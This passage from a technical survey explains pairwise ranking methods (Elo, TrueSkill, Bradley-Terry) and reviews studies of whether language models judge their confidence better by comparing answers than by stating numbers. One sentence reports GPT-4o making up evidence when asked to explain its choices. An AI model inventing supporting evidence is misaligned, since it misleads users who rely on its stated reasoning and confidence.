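R_A and R_B are the current ratings, and E_A is A's expected result. S_A is A's actual result, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K scales the size of each rating change. Suppose the Canberra answer has a rating of 1600, the Tordesillas answer has 1500, and K is 32. The expected results are 0.64 for Canberra and 0.36 for Tordesillas. If the model picks Tordesillas as the answer it is more confident in, Tordesillas gains 32 × (1 − 0.36) = 20.5 points and rises to 1520.5, while Canberra falls to 1579.5. If the model picks Canberra instead, Canberra gains 11.5 points and Tordesillas loses 11.5.

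The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. But the updates make the ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. If two answers start at 1500 and each beats the other once, the one that won last finishes about three points ahead. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but it is a drawback for a fixed set of answers.

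*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a system that Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. It extends Thurstone's model by keeping an estimated skill μ for each player and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that estimate. A surprising result moves μ a long way, especially when σ is large, and σ shrinks as results come in. The system expects a draw when two performances fall within a set margin of each other. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. The service displays μ − 3σ, so they start at zero and climb only as evidence builds up. If a model's answers were scored this way, we could use σ to find the ones that need more comparisons.

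All of these methods can work from plain choices, but a model can also give a probability that one item beats the other. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "hard" Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only the winner of each pair, from a "soft" one, which counts a probability of 0.6 as six tenths of a win. Both versions give the same ranking if the probabilities all fit a single set of scores. The soft version can do worse when the probabilities conflict, because it has to reconcile them. It did worse for some aspects of text quality when the judge was a single model.

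Asking how strongly a judge favors an item may not help. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that reducing graded answers ("strongly A", "slightly B") to plain choices can make a ranking more accurate when the ranking is computed by adding up the answers. The proof assumes that the strength of an answer is statistically independent of the distance between the items, so the grades add only noise. If "strongly" tends to mean a bigger gap, discarding the grades would be a mistake.

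Whether comparisons are worth the extra model calls depends on the alternative. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had open models judge properties of political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. Bradley-Terry scores from comparisons matched human judgments better than direct ratings from 1 to 9, which clustered on a few values. But averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, matched human judgments better still and takes only one call per text. The models were judging texts rather than likelihood, so these results may not hold for confidence.

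### Why the scores are not probabilities of truth

Bradley-Terry scores predict which of two answers a model will pick, but both answers could be wrong. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, and a set of excellent answers can have the same scores as a set of bad guesses. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the average score to zero, so that e^s is the odds that an answer with score s beats an average one. The model would pick an answer with odds of 3 over an average answer from the same set three times in four, but this doesn't mean the answer has a 75% chance of being true.

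The distances between scores are also fragile. In the example, A never lost. Raising its score always makes its four wins more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues cite the general condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. The estimates are finite only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A perfectly consistent judge violates this condition at every step of the ranking. The model infers the distance between two items from how often the weaker one wins, and with such a judge the weaker one never wins, so all the gaps become infinite.

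The remedy is regularization, which adds a little artificial data to hold the scores together. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, describes a "phantom player" with a fixed score of zero. Every real item receives one win and one loss against it, and the experimenter chooses how much weight these results carry. Newman reaches the version with full weight by another route, assuming in advance that an item's chance of beating the average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the five answers, the scores are:

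| Answer | Wins | No phantom player | Phantom results at one tenth weight | Phantom results at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | infinite | 3.35 | 1.43 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D and E | 1 | −1.10 | −1.01 | −0.63 |

The order is the same in every column, but A's lead over B depends mostly on a setting that the experimenter chose.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when training treats such scores as probabilities. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it mustn't touch. Each push has 12 possible outcomes, nine of them hazardous. The true probabilities come from running every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. Shi and colleagues first trained a small language model to predict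 these probabilities from a written description. On layouts it hadn't seen, its estimate of the total probability of a hazardous outcome was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

They then trained the language model further on comparisons. A simulated judge with access to the actual outcome of a push picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The training applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities, treating p_A / (p_A + p_B) as the chance that outcome A would win. The share of its probability that the language model put on outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions rose from 0.8% before this training to between 33% and 43% after it.

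A simpler case shows why. Suppose a cube always stops at the left or right end of a table, each half the time, and never in the middle. "Middle" is nearer to the truth than "right" when the cube stops on the left, and nearer than "left" when it stops on the right. Each of the three outcomes therefore wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a probability of one third. More comparisons won't help, because the formula already fits them perfectly. It would give the right probabilities if one outcome in every compared pair had occurred, but the judge also compares pairs in which neither did.

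The correct probabilities can be worked out from the comparisons. "Left" beats "middle" only when the cube stops on the left, and it wins half the time, so the cube must stop there half the time. By the same reasoning, the cube stops on the right the other half of the time and never in the middle. Shi and colleagues tested a training objective that used the judge's rule in this way. Training with it on the same comparisons left less than 1.5% of the probability on outcomes that never occurred.

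When the robot kept the risk threshold chosen for the original language model, the distortion made it wrongly reject the push in about 13% of conditions, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed this loss because the training had mostly preserved the ranking of conditions by risk. But choosing one requires the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace.

This was one simulated task with one small model, and the judge didn't say which outcome was more likely, so it doesn't test event comparisons directly. If a judge always picked the more likely outcome, the formula would produce a different distortion, pushing all the probability onto the single most likely outcome for the same reason that A's score went to infinity.

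### Restoring a scale with reference events

Comparisons can locate a probability if some of them involve events whose chances we know, like the random draws used earlier to estimate a candidate's chances. We vary the number of red balls in an urn of 100 and ask the model each time whether a claim is more likely to be true than a randomly drawn ball is to be red. If the model's answers reflect a probability of 83.5%, it will answer yes at 50 and 75 red balls, no at 88, yes at 82, no at 85 and 84, and yes at 83. These seven answers place the probability between 83% and 84%.

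A mistake on a close call has little effect on the estimate, since the later answers lead back toward the point where it happened, but a mistake on an easy question does more damage. If the model had answered no at 50, the estimate would have ended up below 50%, whatever the later answers were. Repeating the early questions guards against this with few extra queries.

For 1,000 claims, this method takes 7,000 calls, or 14,000 if we ask in both orders. That is similar to the number of calls for the sparse design in the first table, but this method produces probabilities instead of scores. Alternatively, we can add a few urns to the sparse design as extra items, for example with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 red balls. A claim that scores between the last two urns then has an implied probability between 70% and 90%. Glickman's phantom player also anchors the scores to a fixed point, but its strength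 of zero doesn't correspond to any chance of being true.

The result in either case is the probability implied by the model's choices. It can still be badly calibrated, like a stated number.

### Measuring intransitivity

The Bradley-Terry model produces a ranking even when the choices contradict one another, so we need a separate measure of how contradictory they are. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use one that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced for human judges. It starts by counting circular triads. Any three items that don't form a cycle include exactly one that beats the other two. An item with w wins plays this role in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so we can find the number of circular triads T by subtraction:

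T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2.

The five-answer example has 10 triples, and the wins of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 account for 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of them. The other two, B-C-E and B-D-E, are circular, and both come from E's win over B.

The coefficient of consistency compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n.

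Five items can form at most five circular triads, so ζ = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

With five items, a coefficient of 0.6 is weak evidence that a judge is doing better than chance. A judge who flips a coin for each pair makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, or 2.5 of the 10. This judge's average coefficient is 0.5, and it is 0.6 or higher 47% of the time. With 30 items, the average coefficient from coin flips falls to 0.09, so coefficients from lists of different lengths are hard to compare. The share of triples that are circular, which Qian and colleagues call the cycle rate, has a chance level of one quarter for any length.

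We can also estimate the cycle rate from a sparse design, using the triples in which all three pairs appear. If the experimenter includes each pair with probability 0.4, these make up 0.4³, or 6.4%, of all triples. In one of Pokharel and colleagues' datasets, with 325 people, that still leaves about 360,000 triples.

A cycle in a single run doesn't prove that the judge has circular preferences. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, each with probability 0.6. These probabilities rank A first, B second, and C third, yet independent picks will form a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as coin flips would. Stochastic transitivity avoids this problem by testing the probabilities instead of individual picks. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least ½, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least ½, while strong stochastic transitivity requires it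 to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models imply strong transitivity, because the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C with probability 0.90. A judge who picks A over C only 60% of the time satisfies weak transitivity, so a ranking still makes sense, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three probabilities. Testing either condition requires token probabilities or many runs of the same comparisons.

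Consistency within one set of comparisons is also different from stability between sets. A judge that shuffles the items at random and then answers according to the shuffled order never produces a cycle, but gives an unrelated ranking the next time. Pokharel and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two people should have priority for housing or emergency care, which is a judgment of need rather than likelihood. On all four datasets, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Neither measure can detect a bias that a judge applies consistently, so a model that ranked its answers by their length would get a perfect score on both.

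## Experiments on a model's confidence in its own answers

When a model compares its confidence in its own answers, we can use an answer key to check whether the comparisons are correct as well as consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind in February 2025. They tested five leading models of 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, with subjects ranging from graduate-level science and medical exams to common sense.

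### Comparisons against stated numbers

The experiment scored each model's answers in three ways:

- Direct numbers: the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a single reply.
- Self-consistency: the model answered the same question 15 times, with a number each time, and a formula combined these into one answer and one score.
- Comparisons: the model compared each question and its answer with 15 randomly chosen others, and the experimenters turned the picks into scores with Elo, TrueSkill or Bradley-Terry.

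The table shows the averages over the 14 datasets, with TrueSkill scores for the comparisons.

| Model | Selective AUC: direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons | AUROC: direct | Self-consistency | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
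| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons beat direct numbers for every model. The paper reports an average gain in selective AUC of 0.035 over direct numbers and 0.017 over self-consistency. These averages use the best aggregation method for each model, which could have inflated the gains, but using TrueSkill for all five models only lowers the gain over self-consistency to 0.016. For Gemini, however, using Elo scores would have put comparisons slightly behind self-consistency.

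The advantage of comparisons over self-consistency is much less secure than their advantage over direct numbers. About 60% of the gain in selective AUC over self-consistency comes from Llama. The other four models gain 0.8 points on average, and Claude gains nothing. On AUROC, self-consistency beat comparisons for three of the five models, and its average is also slightly higher when Llama is excluded. The two measures can disagree because self-consistency may choose a different answer from the one that the comparisons score, and because selective AUC also depends on how many answers are right.

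The results also depended on the subject. In college chemistry and conceptual physics, comparisons had the highest selective AUC for all five models. Llama's score in chemistry rose from 0.585 with direct numbers to 0.751 with comparisons. The paper groups three datasets under commonsense reasoning: CommonsenseQA, SIQA (on social situations) and TruthfulQA (on popular misconceptions). On these datasets, self-consistency beat comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

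Comparisons and self-consistency both used 15 calls per question, so neither method had the advantage of more calls. Comparisons led by 1.8 points for GPT-4o and 4.9 for Llama. With five calls each, the leads were 0.9 and 2.2. GPT-4o's lead was already 1.8 points with ten calls, so extra comparisons may stop helping fairly early.

Asking the model directly for a confidence score took one call. Comparisons took 15 more, so the choice between the methods depends on whether a gain of a few points justifies the extra calls. The comparisons also had some help from labelled data, because where a dataset had enough spare questions, Shrivastava and colleagues used 100 of them to tune the aggregation settings for the highest selective AUC. The direct method had some help too, since its prompt was the one that had performed best in their earlier research.

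Because all 14 datasets were multiple choice, no method could have reached a perfect AUROC. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives the limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and a guess is right with probability c, the share of answers it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Known answers can all rank above the wrong ones, but nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those pairs earn half a point. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

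K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

If each question has four options and the model answers half of them correctly, K is 1/3 and the highest possible AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.75 on such a test is therefore only 0.08 below the maximum.

### What the scores leave out

The experiment tested how well the scores ordered the answers, but not whether the scores were calibrated. Shrivastava and colleagues scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 by min-max normalization, which gives the highest-scoring answer 1, the lowest 0, and the rest values in proportion. Although the scaled scores look like probabilities, a model that got every question in a dataset right would still have a score of 0 for the answer it was least sure of.

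*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) shows how this can mislead. It applied the same method to six models' answers to multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. For each model or language, it subtracted the accuracy from the average scaled score and treated the difference as overconfidence. By this measure, the weaker models were overconfident and the stronger ones tended toward underconfidence.

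Min-max scaling could produce that pattern by itself. Suppose two models' scaled scores both average 0.5, which is likely because every win for one question is a loss for another. If one model gets 30% of its answers right and the other 90%, the first will look overconfident and the second underconfident, even if both rank their answers equally well. The paper also found overconfidence in the numbers models stated directly, and this objection doesn't apply to those. It reports no AUROC or selective AUC, so it doesn't show whether comparisons ordered the answers better than directly stated numbers did.

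Anyone repeating the original experiment should also compute the Elo ratings with the paper's Algorithm 2, not its displayed equation. The equation has (s_i − s_j)/K in the exponent, which gives the higher-rated question the lower chance of winning, while the algorithm has the scores in the correct order. The algorithm also uses one constant, K, for both the width of the scale and the size of each update, whereas Elo usually has a separate constant for each. At the default K of 400, a single comparison between two questions rated 1000 moves them to 1200 and 800. With the update size of 32 in the earlier Elo example, they would move to 1016 and 984. The large steps at K = 400 make the ratings depend heavily on the most recent comparisons.

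### Changing the comparison prompt

In a variation using GPT-4o and Elo scores, Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model to explain its choice, and selective AUC fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.868. Explaining sometimes made the choice harder because the model made up evidence and ended up confident in both answers.

Hiding the answers had a larger effect. When the model saw only the two questions, its selective AUC fell to 0.819, still close to the 0.840 for the direct numbers it gave along with its answers. The question alone therefore contains much of the information needed to judge confidence.

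The drop of 5.3 points does not isolate the effect of the answers, because the variant both hid them and replaced the wording about confidence with "Which question is more difficult?" A model might judge difficulty by how hard people find a question, but confidence by its own chance of success. Asking the confidence question with the answers hidden would separate the two effects.

### The human version of the task

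Psychologists use a similar task, called confidence forced choice, to study how well people judge their own decisions. In vision scientist Pascal Mamassian's version, a person makes two perceptual decisions, such as whether each of two faint patterns tilts left or right. They then choose the decision they think is more likely to be correct.

People use confidence scales differently. One person might say "90%" where another with the same evidence says "70%", and either might avoid the ends of the scale. Models' tendency to report 0.9 or 0.95 looks like the same kind of problem. A forced choice between two decisions avoids this problem because it has no scale, but it can still reflect other biases, such as a preference for the first option or for a familiar topic.

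Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, cite this research as a precedent for their comparison task. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which are smaller than most of the models in the earlier experiment. Their prompt differs from the human method in that the model picks the question it is more confident about before answering either one. The judgment is therefore a prediction about two future answers, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues asked about answers the model had already given.

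### Two smaller models before training

The next table gives each model's discrimination before any extra training. For numerical confidence scores, this is the AUROC. For comparisons, it is how often the model picked the question it went on to answer correctly, among pairs where it got one question right and the other wrong.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini: number | GPT-4.1-mini: comparison | Llama: number | Llama: comparison |
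|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Neither comparisons nor numbers were consistently better. For GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons were far better than numbers on GSM8K and LegalBench but no better than chance on TruthfulQA. For Llama, comparisons were slightly worse than numbers on average, although they had a large advantage in the earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from the same family.

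However, the experiment was not designed to compare the two methods, and the conditions differed in several ways. The model stated its number after answering but made its comparison before answering, which should favor the numbers. On the other hand, the test used only pairs of questions that differed in consistency, measured as the share of matching answers when the model answered each question ten times. This excluded some of the closest calls, which should favor the comparisons. The answers could also differ between the methods, because the comparison prompt required the model to answer two questions at once.

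The comparison scores are also less precise than 1,000 test pairs per dataset would suggest, because only pairs with one right and one wrong answer count. GPT-4.1-mini got about 80% of the TruthfulQA questions right when it answered them one at a time, which implies about 300 usable pairs and a standard error of about 0.03. Its score of 0.47 is therefore consistent with chance, and differences of a few hundredths elsewhere in the table mean little. The gap on GSM8K is too large to be explained by sampling error.

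Differences in AUROC down a column also don't show that a model judges its own answers better in one subject than in another, because AUROC tends to rise with the model's ability at the task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium do three two-choice tasks and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the model's sensitivity at the task itself. A model that can barely do a task has little information to base its confidence on, however well it uses that information.

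Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual sensitivity gives a ratio of 1 if the ratings use all the available information, and less if they don't. Servajean and Servajean found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when classifying the sentiment of sentences than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. The correction works best for two-choice tasks, so it would be hard to apply to most of the datasets here.

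Self-consistency again performed well. Steyvers and colleagues report it for three datasets, where agreement among ten sampled answers gave AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.80, 0.86 and 0.80 for Llama. All six are higher than the corresponding scores for both numbers and comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons on TriviaQA came within 0.01.

### Training on numbers, comparisons or both

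Steyvers and colleagues mainly tested whether training could improve these judgments, and whether improvement in one kind would carry over to the other. They created the training examples from the ten sampled answers. For numerical confidence, the target was the accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement, plus a little random noise. If answers with 8 out of 10 agreement were right 35% of the time, the model learned to output a number close to 0.35. For comparisons, the target was the question with the higher agreement. Neither kind of training taught the models new answers, and their accuracy hardly changed.

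Training on numbers raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC by 0.17 on average and lowered its ECE by 0.57 on new questions from the datasets used in training. On GSM8K, where the model had stated high confidence but been right only about a fifth of the time, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Training on comparisons helped less. The model's picks matched the ranking by agreement 12 percentage points more often, but they identified the correct answer only 5 percentage points more often.

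The noise in the targets reduced the bunching of stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the model trained with noise used 81 different numbers, and the one trained without it used 12. But average AUROC was almost the same, at 0.76 with the noise and 0.77 without it. This is further evidence that a coarse scale is not the main reason stated numbers discriminate poorly.

The improvements mostly did not carry over from one task to the other. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on comparisons, the average AUROC of its stated numbers on three new datasets fell by 0.02, and ECE did not change. After it was trained on numbers, its picks matched the ranking by agreement slightly less often. Llama also showed little transfer.

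Joint training on both tasks generally did better than training on one. GPT-4.1-mini's average AUROC for stated numbers on the new datasets was 0.65 before training, 0.70 after training on numbers alone and 0.74 after joint training. The match between its comparisons and the ranking by agreement rose from 0.67 after comparison training to 0.73 after joint training. Llama's stated numbers improved by a similar amount, but the match for its comparisons fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Steyvers and colleagues note that models generally learn more from larger and more varied training sets, so the gains needn't come from combining these two tasks in particular.

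### Whether these are separate skills

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as "distinct metacognitive routines" rather than as two expressions of one signal. The lack of transfer supports this, but a simpler possibility is that a model has a single internal signal of how likely it is to be right and must learn separately how to express it in each format. Learning to write 0.35 instead of 0.95 after a doubtful answer doesn't obviously teach a model to write "Q2" instead of "Q1". Training would then improve how the model reports its confidence without changing the underlying signal. The paper suggests distinguishing these possibilities in future research.

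The tasks also differ in timing as well as format. The model gives a number after answering, so it can use its answer, but it makes a comparison before answering either question, so it has only the questions to use. Poor transfer between the tasks might reflect this difference. We could remove it by asking for both numbers and comparisons about the same set of completed answers, as in the earlier experiment.

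Comparison training did have some effect on stated numbers. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, one of the training datasets, it raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated numbers from 0.52 to 0.60, about half the gain from training on numbers. The paper reports a pooled change of 0.00 in how often the model's picks identified the correct answer after training on numbers. But the changes on the three new datasets were −0.03, +0.08 and +0.04, which looks more like a small, uncertain gain. Still, the results show that developers shouldn't expect training on numbers to produce good comparisons, or training on comparisons to produce good numbers.

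### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty

A model can do well at comparing its confidence in two of its own answers without using any information specific to itself. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, the right one usually belongs to the easier question. If questions that are hard for one model are hard for most others, the model only needs to estimate which question is harder for language models in general.

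Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they answered yes or no rather than giving numeric confidence or comparing questions. On a general-knowledge benchmark made from SQuAD, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' judgments. The models mostly agreed on which questions were harder and differed in how readily they said yes.

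Moran and Whiting tested for self-knowledge by comparing pairs of models on the same question. If models have self-knowledge, one that reports it can answer a question should do better on it than one that reports it can't. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.037 on the SQuAD questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. In most benchmarks, even this small effect disappeared between models of similar accuracy. Their measure, which they call "pairwise calibration", compares two models on one question, whereas an own-answer comparison involves one model and two questions.

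The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The effect there came from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason at length and the other hadn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first, then based their judgment on how that had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The method is still a good one for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust.

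They also asked a few models for the same judgment 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a confidence score. In six of seven cases, the average judgment of all the models predicted whether a model would be right better than that model's own score did. For Claude 3 Haiku on the SQuAD questions, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model's own score.

Two other papers reached similar conclusions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama model predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. Qwen, the stronger model, was the better predictor, probably because it more often knew the right answer. The models still showed little self-knowledge when the answers were hidden to remove that benefit.

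*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) studied certainty scores computed from token probabilities. One such score was higher for the right attempt than the wrong one 80% of the time when the attempts came from different questions, but only 58% of the time when they were attempts at the same question. The score mainly separated easy questions from hard ones, and was much worse at separating right and wrong attempts at the same question. The overall AUROC of 0.799 didn't reveal this because over 99% of the pairs in an ordinary AUROC calculation came from different questions. Comparisons of a model's confidence in its own answers also pair different questions, so they too could mainly reflect question difficulty.

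This helps explain why GPT-4o did nearly as well by ranking questions by difficulty, without seeing its answers, as it did by stating its confidence as a number. Another model could also inspect GPT-4o's answers and notice that one looked wrong, so the improvement when GPT-4o could see them isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. A direct test would be to have another model make the same comparisons about GPT-4o's answers. If it did equally well, GPT-4o's choices would give no evidence of knowledge that another model couldn't get by reading the answers.

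*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or delegate it. For most models, earlier signs of uncertainty, such as token probabilities, predicted which questions the model delegated, even after accounting for surface features of the questions. The effect was stronger in larger and more recent models. A second game tested whether models would change answers they had reason to think were wrong. They made at most half the changes they should have.

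Moran and Whiting's method may also miss some self-knowledge. A single yes or no can't show that a model is slightly surer of one question than another, and the models gave their main judgments before answering. The text they wrote before each judgment sometimes contained information that the judgment didn't reflect. On LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own judgments had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A simple statistical model reached 0.788 using features of the question and of Gemini's written reasoning, such as its length and the number of hedging words. Comparisons might recover some of this information, but Moran and Whiting didn't test them.

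Whether a ranking comes from self-knowledge or from a general sense of difficulty makes little difference for deciding which answers to check. The source matters more when a model's weaknesses are unusual. On SQuAD questions where the models disagreed, the correlation between the shared confidence factor and the shared performance factor fell from 0.59 to 0.23, and a ranking based on shared difficulty is least useful for those questions. The source also matters for honesty, because a ranking based on general difficulty doesn't necessarily reflect anything about the model's own state.

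### Newer models

No published study appears to replicate Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. The closest studies use other methods or tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 100 trivia questions. It used stated numbers, a separate estimate of the probability that a given answer was true, and repeated answers, but didn't ask the models to compare questions. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested stated numbers, self-consistency and a combination of the two. That combination would be a harder baseline for comparisons to beat than stated numbers alone.

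Comparisons may have less of an advantage with newer models, because the confidence numbers these models state have improved. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that asking for stated confidence made older models less accurate, while newer flagship models kept their accuracy. Those models were judging other texts, so the result may not hold for their own answers. Among the 2024 models, comparisons improved least on direct numbers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had the highest selective AUC.

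*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, still gave the maximum confidence rating for nearly every question, with AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. However, their average confidence had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, so the ratings contained some usable information.

A related kind of comparison did help small models. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters judge whether answer options were true. Asking a multiple-choice question with two opposing hypotheses about an option worked better overall than asking for a number from 0 to 10 for each hypothesis. Because both hypotheses were about the same option, this doesn't show whether the models could compare their confidence in answers to different questions.

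The closest test with recent models had results unfavorable to comparisons. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matched Reddit profiles belonging to the same person. GPT-5.2 checked the proposed matches and gave each a confidence score. The researchers then had GPT-5-mini compare the confirmed matches in pairs, over 15 rounds, and sorted them by the results. They measured recall, the share of true matches the system found, at cutoffs where a given percentage of the accepted matches were correct.

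| Accepted matches that were correct | Recall with confidence scores | Recall with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 7.0% |

The confidence scores came from a much stronger model, which had also reasoned at length about each match, so the result doesn't separate the effect of comparing from the effect of using a weaker judge. It does show that giving the comparisons to a cheaper model, which is tempting because they need many calls, can lose more accuracy than the comparisons add.

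## Experiments on events, claims and quantities

When a model compares two claims about the world, researchers can check its answer against the facts, and the model can usually give a number for each claim too. Researchers can therefore test which method orders items more accurately. They ask the model for a separate number for each item and sort the items by those numbers, then ask the same model to compare the items, and check both orders against the truth.

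### Choices against the model's own estimates

Lehmann and colleagues ran this test on ten kinds of quantity, including river lengths, city populations, building heights and the heat of chili peppers. They took up to 1,000 well-known examples of each from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They paired each example with a random one from the lower half of the range and another from the upper half, so some comparisons were close and others were obvious.

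The researchers gave the models 12 prompts for each pair of items, using three wordings that asked which item was larger and three that asked which was smaller, each in both orders. They also asked for each item's value in three wordings and kept the reply that the model was most confident in, judging by its token probabilities. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The choices are event comparisons, but the numbers are estimates in kilometers or inhabitants rather than numeric confidence, so comparing the two methods doesn't test how well the models state probabilities.

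For all ten models, the estimates ordered substantially more pairs correctly than the models' choices did. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Choices improved with model size, but estimates did not always improve. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave estimates that ordered the pairs better than those of much larger models that made better choices. The larger models' advantage in choosing therefore can't come from more accurate knowledge alone.

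The estimates were more accurate than the choices for every model, so for every model they were also right in most of the conflicts between the two. A pair has only two possible answers, so when the estimate and the choice conflict, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the conflicts. As a hypothetical example, if the estimates order 85% of pairs correctly, the choices 70%, and the two conflict on 25%, then only the estimate is right on 20% of all pairs and only the choice on 5%. The estimates are therefore right in four out of five conflicts.

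Some details of the method favored the estimates. When a reply contained several numbers, the software kept the one closest to the true value, because models sometimes added a year or a second unit. The researchers also dropped pairs for which a model gave no usable number. Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a usable number 11% of the time on average, and almost half the time for one kind of quantity. The researchers selected one estimate out of three but scored the 12 choices about each pair separately. A majority vote over both orders would have canceled much of the position bias and might have narrowed the gap.

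### What sways the choices

Lehmann and colleagues tested three shortcuts that a model might use instead of its estimates. The model could favor an item because of its place in the prompt, its fame, or its name's tendency to appear near words such as "longest" or "tallest". They measured fame by page views and word association by the similarity of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing how words are used. By that measure, "jalapeño" is closer to "hottest" than "Pepper X" is, although Pepper X is about 150 times as hot.

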